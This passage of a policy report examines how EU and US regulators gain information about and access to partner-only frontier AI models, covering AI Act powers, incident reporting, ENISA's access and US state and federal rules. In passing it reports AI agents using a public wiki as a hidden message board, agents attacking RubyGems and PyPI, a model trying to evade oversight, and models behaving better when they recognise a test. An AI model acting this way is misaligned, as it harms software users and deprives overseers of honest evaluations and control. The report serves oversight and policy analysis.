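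Some evidence reaches regulators only if people report it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened three reporting channels and treats what it receives as confidential. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI models or systems. The Complaint Tool lets any person or company report an AI system that the office supervises. The third channel lets companies that build AI systems on another provider's model report that provider.

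A whistleblower is the best source on things that only staff see, such as a test result that was left out of the Model Report or a decision to release a model over the safety team's objections. Even an anonymous tip is useful if it includes a document's name, because the Commission can then request the document under Article 91 instead of relying on the tip. But few employees may know about a restricted model, so a company might easily guess who talked. Many also work in the United States, where European law can do little to protect them from dismissal.

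Companies that build on a model notice different problems. A firm whose email filter depends on it will notice if the model suddenly refuses harmless requests, ignores instructions or changes without warning. It may also find that the developer's documentation doesn't match the model's behaviour. These firms have a channel for reporting problems to the AI Office, but it is poorly suited to many partner-only releases. A bank that uses a model to scan its own code, for example, is a customer and may not count as a company that builds AI systems on the model. It could write to the AI Office anyway, but a partner has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since the developer can usually end its access.

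Partners' experience is more useful for checking particular facts than for judging the model as a whole. An official could ask several partners when they first used the model, which instructions they received and whether the developer told them about any incidents. The dates they give should match the developer's, even if partners started several weeks before the public announcement, as they did with Mythos Preview.

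Outside evaluators can test whether a safeguard works as well as the company believes. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount. Anthropic could have described those systems to a regulator in good faith without mentioning these vulnerabilities, because it didn't know about them. An official should ask what evaluators had access to, how long they had and what they could not test, because a clean result from a short test of one component is weak evidence that the whole system is secure.

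All these checks take time, and the AI Office has few people to do them. Before the office's powers took effect, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They now also have replies from dozens of companies to read. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it directly, but that requires specialists too.

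### OpenAI's incident report of September 2026

A dispute over one of OpenAI's incident reports shows how officials and outsiders can discover that a company has reported late or said too little. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed a report about the incident. Cornelißen describes what happened when journalists asked about the report.

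Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. To tell whether a report was late, an official needs to know when the company became aware of the incident and when it filed. The Commission has the filing date and could seek the other by asking OpenAI for the earliest internal message about the wiki and the names of everyone who received it.

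Even with both dates, it might be hard to tell whether OpenAI filed its report on time. If its leaders had known for weeks and the company filed only in September, it missed the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches by a wide margin. But OpenAI could argue that leaving messages on a wiki wasn't a serious breach and that it filed the report as a precaution. Outsiders can't determine whether the report was late while the Commission withholds the filing date. The Commission may have good reason to keep the report's contents confidential, but the date alone would reveal very little.

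Regnier said more about quality, telling journalists that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned to take. He did not say what OpenAI's report lacked, but his remarks seem critical of it. Nobody can check a company's claim if it writes only that it has strengthened its test environment, but if it writes that it cut off a particular group of test machines from the internet on 20 August, an evaluator can try to reach the internet from one of them.

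In its later questions, the Commission asked for this kind of detail. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

That last question may be the most useful. As Cornelißen notes, researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software library RubyGems in May. Officials can't tell from the reports a company has filed whether it left out an incident. But if the Commission formally requests a complete list and researchers later find an incident missing from it, the company has given an incomplete answer and can face a fine for that alone.

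## Getting access to the model itself

Officials can learn from documents only what a developer tested and chose to write down. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test the model itself, even if the developer objects.

### When the Commission can demand access

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the provision, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

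- to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information the office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate risks across the EU from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

To use the compliance ground, the office must first ask for information, and it should be able to show what it asked for, what it received and what remains unclear. The systemic-risk ground doesn't require a prior request, and the words "in particular" mean that the office doesn't have to wait for an alert either. If speed matters, the office would therefore do better to rely on this ground for a restricted model that clearly carries systemic risk.

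Either way, the office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It needs the Board's opinion but not its consent. The Board's ordinary meetings are months apart (Uuk reports that it met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March), so in an urgent case the office would presumably have to consult it between meetings.

The office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This is optional, but an official who doesn't know how a company runs its model will struggle to write a sensible request for access. The request must contain much the same formal details as a request for information, as well as the Commission's reasons.

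Article 92 doesn't widen the Act's scope, so a developer that has kept its model off the EU market can resist a demand for access with the same arguments it would use against a demand for documents.

### What an access decision can require

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details, in binding rules on how the Commission uses its powers. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers did.

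A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider must supply, as well as the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. These details can decide whether a test is possible at all. Suppose an evaluator wants to run a model 1,000 times against one piece of software, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD, and each run takes three hours. The test takes 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, with ten runs at a time, but only 15 hours with 200 at a time. The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation, and a breach is much easier to prove if the decision sets a numerical minimum.

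The regulation lists several levels of access that the Commission can demand:

- an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define but which presumably means the tools that the company's own staff use;
- source code, which could include the code of the filters around the model;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while it is working.

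The Commission can ask for every level of access that employees have, and the wording does not rule out more. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer could reasonably object if the Commission demanded the model's weights only to test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

Copying the weights to Brussels would also create a security problem by giving thieves another target. The Commission could avoid this by examining the model on the developer's servers, since the decision can set the conditions of access.

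The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspects. But the same logs help the provider notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password. A sensible compromise would be to record who connects and when, but not what they type.

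### Matching the access to the test

The regulation doesn't match levels of access to particular tests, so an official has to start from what the office wants to find out.

An API is mostly enough to test whether a model can find software flaws. Evaluators would put unfamiliar programs on an isolated network, then count the flaws the model finds and the attacks that succeed. The programs should contain flaws that nobody had published when the model's training ended, because the model might otherwise remember them. Evaluators would also need a version of the model without cyber safeguards, plus the software and instructions that the developer uses to get the best results. Without these, a failure may reflect the evaluators' setup rather than the model's ability.

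A partner's account comes close to this but has some drawbacks. Anthropic's programme by default lets approved users work on their own code, which may already be familiar and may not be comparable with what other testers use. The account may also have usage limits, and the developer can watch the test.

To check whether safeguards hold, evaluators need the exact version that users get. They also need the same model without its safeguards, so that they can tell whether the safeguards stop it from helping an attacker or it lacks the ability. They would then make thousands of attempts to get round the safeguards. The filters' source code would help, as would the score the filters give each message, since the scores would show which attempts nearly succeeded. An ordinary customer who made that many attempts might lose the account within a day. A partner with a restricted model may also have the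 wrong safeguards to test. For example, an account for Mythos 5.2 would reveal little about the filters on Fable 5.2.

Some safeguards depend on the developer noticing misuse in its logs. To test these, the office would have to leave logging on, ideally without telling the developer's monitoring team which account belongs to the evaluators.

The hardest of these tasks is finding out whether a model behaves differently during a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and its answers alone may not reveal this. This is a realistic concern with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI itself said that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

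Evaluators with API access can make their tests more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Deeper access also lets them look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour was probably partly a response to the test. This is not conclusive, because the same pattern may affect other things the model does. The work requires either the weights or the ability to inspect and modify the system as it runs, neither of which an ordinary partner's account provides.

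Regulators can study open-weight models without asking the developer for access. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure in October. Officials may therefore find it easier to study the internals of an open-weight Chinese model than those of a US model released only to selected partners.

### Outside experts and emergency measures

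The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can pick members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose from a list it draws up after an open call, or hire evaluators through ordinary procurement. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't qualify.

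Many of the people who know these models best have worked with the companies that make them. Irregular examined GPT-6 Cyber, XBOW tested Mythos Preview, and a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. If they did this work under contract, it would count against their appointment by the Commission. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude contractors, though, so the Commission could probably still appoint a firm that had worked for Google to test a model from Anthropic. Anthropic might object to a rival's contractor examining its weights.

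The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then prevent a company from making a model available on the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

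In principle, the Commission could use interim measures to hold back a release while it tests the model. But it has no ground for them if the developer appears to have followed every rule, however dangerous the model is. Refusing a valid demand for access would arguably be an infringement, which would give the Commission that ground.

### How Europe obtained access in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Commission had none of these powers and could only ask for access. The AI Office was already in regular contact with the company, and by early June the Commission and ENISA were referring to "several productive meetings", Agence Europe reported. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen urging her to secure access for ENISA, according to The Next Web. Parliament's internal market committee asked Anthropic to appear at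 a public hearing, but the company declined, saying it had received too little notice.

OpenAI made its own offer the following week. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission offering access to a new model. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Osborne said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. The timing probably helped OpenAI, since its main rival was being criticized for refusing a meeting.

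Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency couldn't yet use the model, although some coverage that week treated the access as already in place. The two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way to connect.

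The EU's cybersecurity agency took all summer to get access to Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites a Bloomberg report that the parties argued for months over the nature and scope of the access. The US government's June order, which barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, also delayed access.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5. This confirmation came 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about 100 days after Anthropic's offer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

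The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of four models that reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. ENISA therefore started with at least one documented failure that it could try to reproduce, if its terms of access allowed it.

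ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Techzine reports that it may use the model only for defence and didn't receive Mythos 5.1, which was then the latest version. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) presents the access as a chance for officials to examine the model without relying solely on the developer's assessments. ENISA can see for itself how well Mythos 5 finds flaws, but a restriction to defensive use could stop it from measuring how well the model attacks.

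ENISA got both models by agreement. AFP quoted a Commission spokesman attributing the access to Mythos 5 to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Next Web credited Article 55 of the AI Act and called ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create. But Article 55 sets out duties for providers. The power to examine a model comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission and its AI Office.

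### Developments since September

There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. In October and November it relied on requests for information. In late November the civil society groups behind the open letter to EU leaders were urging it to move on to evaluations and then, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market, which suggests they knew of no evaluation in progress. The Commission doesn't have to announce evaluations, so it could have started one without making it public. If it finds the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it can open an evaluation on the compliance ground.

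No one has publicly confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has since opened applications for Mythos 5.2 even to individual security researchers, so it would be strange if ENISA still had only an older version. ENISA might still have to accept the same terms as an ordinary customer.

The European Commission has meanwhile tried to make the negotiated route more predictable. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the Commission complained that developers often don't explain how they choose who gets restricted models, and it promised two things by the end of the year.

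One measure is a "Blueprint" for access, which the European Commission is writing with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It should contain criteria for deciding which European organisations get access and what security they must have in place. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned restricted releases, and set out what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Blueprint is only guidance, and The Record reported that Virkkunen ruled out new legislation to accompany the plan.

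The other is a secure platform on which public bodies and infrastructure operators can test AI for defensive work. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform won't help an agency that a developer has refused access. The Commission also states that the platform's purpose is not to evaluate models for compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office would still need Article 92 for that, however well ENISA ran the platform.

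### Negotiated and compulsory access

The two routes differ in what they can deliver, though only one of them has had a public trial.

| | Negotiated access in 2026 | Compulsory access under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a week after release for GPT-6 Astra, five months after the first announcement for Mythos | The Commission sets the deadline, after consulting the Board |
| Depth | For Mythos 5, defensive use only | As much as employees have, or more, if the evaluation needs it |
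| Version | Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 | The Commission names the model and components it needs |
| Independence | The developer has to agree to the terms | The Commission sets the terms, chooses the experts and can have logging switched off |

Compelled access looks better than voluntary access on depth, model version and independence, but it probably wouldn't be faster than the week OpenAI took. The office first has to consult the Board and write a detailed decision, and the developer can ask for a longer deadline or go to court. A reluctant company may also do only what the decision requires. Evaluators get better results when the developer's engineers help them set up the model, and the threat of a fine is unlikely to secure willing help.

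The Mythos talks show the weakness of relying on goodwill. ENISA had to bargain for months and still didn't get the newest version. An agency in that position also has a reason to be tactful about what it finds, because it will want access to the next model. This could affect its work even if the developer makes no threats.

The legal power may have helped the negotiations. Virkkunen had told Parliament that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the powers took effect in August, according to Agence Europe. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 within six weeks of the powers taking effect. But the US restrictions had also eased over the summer, and the Commission hasn't said whether the legal pressure made a difference.

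Compulsion can't replace every agreement. The AI Office can demand access to a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but not to scan hospital software for flaws, which is closer to what ENISA wants to do. A demand may also fail if it conflicts with another government's orders. If the US again barred foreigners from using a model, the developer would have to defy either the US or the EU, and it would probably defy the EU.

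### Who would do the testing

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. They mostly have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is the right expertise for testing a model like Mythos. But they also have to handle Model Reports, incident reports and the replies from more than 30 companies. An evaluation that needed ten of them for two months would occupy about a quarter of the unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article which found that shortages of staff and money had already hampered enforcement.

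The terms of employment make it harder to build up expertise. Farrell writes that the office's technology specialists have contracts that are renewable every year, for up to six years in total. Someone who joined in 2025 would have to leave by 2031, just when they had become most useful to the office and, presumably, to any company it supervises. Farrell also noted in April that the post of lead scientific adviser, which the Commission first advertised in late 2024, was still vacant.

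Outside evaluators could do part of the work, and Farrell mentions a €9 million tender for third-party evaluations. If each specialist costs €200,000 a year, including computing, this would pay for 15 people for three years. A team of that size would be useful, but it couldn't evaluate every new model from every large developer.

The European Commission admits in its Action Plan that most of the leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU. It is planning a call to establish a European evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. This body would test models for developers, who need outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, and also support the AI Office. These roles could conflict, because if developers paid the body for tests, those contracts would count against it whenever the Commission wanted to appoint it as an independent expert. The Commission could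 avoid this by paying for the tests itself, or by keeping separate teams for developers and for the AI Office.

### Approval before release

Under current rules, a developer decides when to release a model, and the Commission needs a legal reason to intervene. Farrell proposes reversing this for models with systemic risk by requiring authorisation. He points out that the AI Act already requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before companies sell AI systems for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement. There is no equivalent for the most capable general-purpose models, and he suggests adding one when the EU next revises the Act.

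Farrell's best argument is that one company's caution doesn't bind its competitors. A week after Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which he considered similarly capable, with far fewer restrictions on access. An approval requirement would also change who suffers from delay. During the five months it took ENISA to get access to Mythos, Anthropic could keep selling the model to its partners. A developer waiting for approval to sell in Europe would want to provide access and test results as soon as possible.

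Requiring approval could have serious drawbacks. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, the Commission's leadership hadn't decided whether to tighten AI rules, because of the economic and geopolitical harm that could result if other countries didn't follow. The Next Web notes that the US government already treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Developers could also release their models everywhere except Europe. European hospitals would then lack a tool for finding flaws in their software, while attackers elsewhere might have something similar. A partner-only release in America would not need European approval.

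Developers and regulators also have no agreed standard of acceptable risk for a general-purpose model, whereas a drug company can define in advance what its trial should show. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Models change after release, so the law would have to say how large a change requires a new approval. The AI Office could easily become a bottleneck, which is the only one of these problems that better funding would solve.

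A weaker rule might provide much of the benefit. Developers could be required to give the AI Office access to a model a few weeks before its first release in the EU, but they wouldn't need permission to release it. If the office's tests pointed to a breach of the Act and a serious, urgent danger, the Commission could use its existing power to order interim measures. Otherwise the release would proceed on schedule. This wouldn't cover a model that isn't released in the EU, but the office wouldn't have to start negotiating for access after everyone else had begun using the model.

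## The United States: state disclosure laws, federal testing and approved customers

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but its government has had more influence over partner-only releases than any European regulator. In 2026 federal officials tested models by agreement with their developers, temporarily took two of Anthropic's models off the market and approved the first customers for one of OpenAI's. Most of the legal duties to disclose information come from two states, California and New York.

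### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. The amendment aligned many of the act's definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

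Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations can therefore have duties in the EU but none in either state. Most of the state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

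| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | The same |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
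| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Recipient of summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

For a restricted model, the transparency report is the most useful of these documents. It must give the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on how customers may use it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer can publish all this information in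 a system card instead of a separate report.

Neither law requires a developer to name its partners or explain why it chose them. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send the original to the state. The EU's Code of Practice is much stricter about what a signatory may withhold from the AI Office.

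The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the money.

### Whether partner access counts as deployment

A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Both laws treat a model as deployed once an outside party can use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require public access. A developer covered by SB 53 that gives a new model to ten American partners must therefore publish a report by the day they get it, although the same release might not entitle the AI Office to any information.

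The laws make an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A security lab such as Irregular or a government body can therefore test a model without triggering the duty to publish. A bank that scans its own software with the model is using it, even if it also sends the developer comments. A partner that tries an early version on real code for a month and reports what went wrong is harder to classify, because the laws don't specify how to decide which purpose is primary, or whether the developer's purpose or the partner's counts.

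Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, when many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If the model's training passed 10^26 operations, as seems likely, SB 53 required a report by the time the first partner got the model for its own use. Anthropic could argue that the partners were only evaluating the model until the launch. That would be a good argument if they spent those weeks reporting on the model's performance, but not if they were already using it to repair their systems.

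California's law probably required some kind of report, which would make publishing the system card less voluntary than it looked, though a far shorter report would have been enough.

A developer's own use of a model doesn't count as deployment in either state. The original text of New York's bill, from the State Senate, also counted using a frontier model as deployment, except for purposes such as training or evaluation. Under that text, a company whose engineers used an unreleased model to write code for its products would have deployed it. Under the amended law, the company has to report on such use only in its confidential summaries.

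Those summaries can easily miss a model that stays in-house for a short time. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and a company could begin and end such use between two summaries three months apart. California also lets the developer choose a longer schedule if it is reasonable. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, so a developer that makes no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send.

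### Incidents and follow-up questions

The states define a serious incident much more narrowly than the EU's Code does. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The remaining category, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

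The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the first three definitions, because it caused no known injuries and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report it in California would depend on whether, and how seriously, its agents had deceived the company. The Code's five-day deadline applies to any serious cybersecurity breach.

State officials who receive a vague report can do little about it under these laws. Neither law has an equivalent of Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand further information. An attorney general can use the office's general powers to investigate a suspected violation, but needs some reason to suspect one. New York can do more, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Each large developer there must also name a contact person to receive the office's inquiries, although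 the law doesn't expressly require anyone to answer them.

California also protects whistleblowers, which gives regulators another source of information. A developer can't use a contract to stop employees who assess or manage safety risks from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it can't punish them for doing so. The provision doesn't mention foreign regulators, so an employee who wrote to the AI Office couldn't safely rely on it.

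### CAISI's testing agreements

Federal officials get most of their technical knowledge from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

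Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Its testers can then measure abilities that the safeguards would hide. CyberScoop reports that CAISI looks for offensive hacking skills and help with biological or nuclear weapons, among other dangers.

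The legal basis is each company's consent. CAISI can't compel a developer to sign, and Meta isn't among the five that have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements also did nothing to inform the public about the testing. CAISI did publish some of its reviews, but in June administration officials told it to pause while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISI as a tiny division that had stopped publishing its research.

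The center also lost its director, Chris Fall, who left in July after three months, and it had no permanent leader in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a September order, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Such an arrangement may get test results to decision-makers faster, but it also makes the results harder for anyone else to trust, particularly if those decision-makers are negotiating with the company.

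### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. The review has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this by using a classified set of tests.
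2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can work together to select the partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, so it also covers partner-only releases. Some news reports, including the one carried by AsiaOne, instead described it as a review before public release. European rules have no comparable step for a model going only to partners outside the EU.

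Thirty days is quite long compared with how fast developers work. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so a full review starting that day would have lasted until 26 March. Many partners had the model several weeks before 7 April, so some would probably have had to wait. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer in a hurry could offer a shorter review.

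Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. For companies that take part, it expects closer cooperation but also more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. It adds that collecting so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract attackers.

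The government also learns about models by using them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a smaller group. Within days the Commerce Department directed the company to block foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check the nationality of every user and every employee at its business customers.

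The government cited national security. A July report by the broadcaster CNBC, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), links to an earlier CNBC story that calls the restrictions export controls. That would explain the focus on foreigners, since US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, was among those involved. If export controls were the basis, the directive didn't contradict the executive order, because the order's promise of no mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under that section of the order.

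An export restriction gives a company a strong reason to answer questions, though it doesn't produce test results. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and weeks of negotiation followed. Anthropic would have had to show officials enough evidence to change their minds. But Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to reopen access, so the evidence may not have been what settled the matter.

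On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days. Officials may have cared most about who the users were, since they could review a short list of defenders but not the public. If they had considered only how dangerous each model was, they would probably have restored Fable 5 first.

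Many experts rejected the government's reasoning. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity specialist and former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne. Stamos works for an AI security company and had seen only part of the evidence, but the government published no findings that would let anyone check his claim.

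### OpenAI's approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only customers the administration had approved could use it, about 20 at first. OpenAI didn't name them. The company said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks.

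OpenAI complied but objected to the process, saying it shouldn't become "the long-term default". It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. The legal basis was weaker than in Anthropic's case, since OpenAI described a request, not an order. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two products, so the company had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

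By approving customers, the government learns who has access, which European officials would have to request formally. It also sees who applied and presumably knows why it accepted or rejected each applicant, but it doesn't automatically learn more about the model.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that this was becoming general practice. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One person said future releases would require explicit approval for each partner. Another said a new programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats these claims but relies on CNBC's sources.

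Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to set up with other agencies and industry. Its official job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order's passage on the clearinghouse doesn't mention choosing customers, but agencies that decide whose software to scan first could easily end up advising on who needs the model.

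By contrast, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This matches the text of the executive order but is hard to reconcile with events in June, when Commerce stopped one release and OpenAI attributed the limits on another to the government.

The access rules that Anthropic introduced in October suggest that CNBC's sources were partly right. Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government only for the tier that covers power grids and interbank transfers. It aims to answer some applicants in two days, which would hardly be feasible if officials also had to approve every member of the other tiers. Government approval seems to have continued for the tier with the highest stakes, though private arrangements could go further than the published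 rules.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, worried about delay. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, he warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules. A published procedure with deadlines would address most of Trahan's complaints, and might address some of Sacks's if it was fast.

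### An unpublished framework

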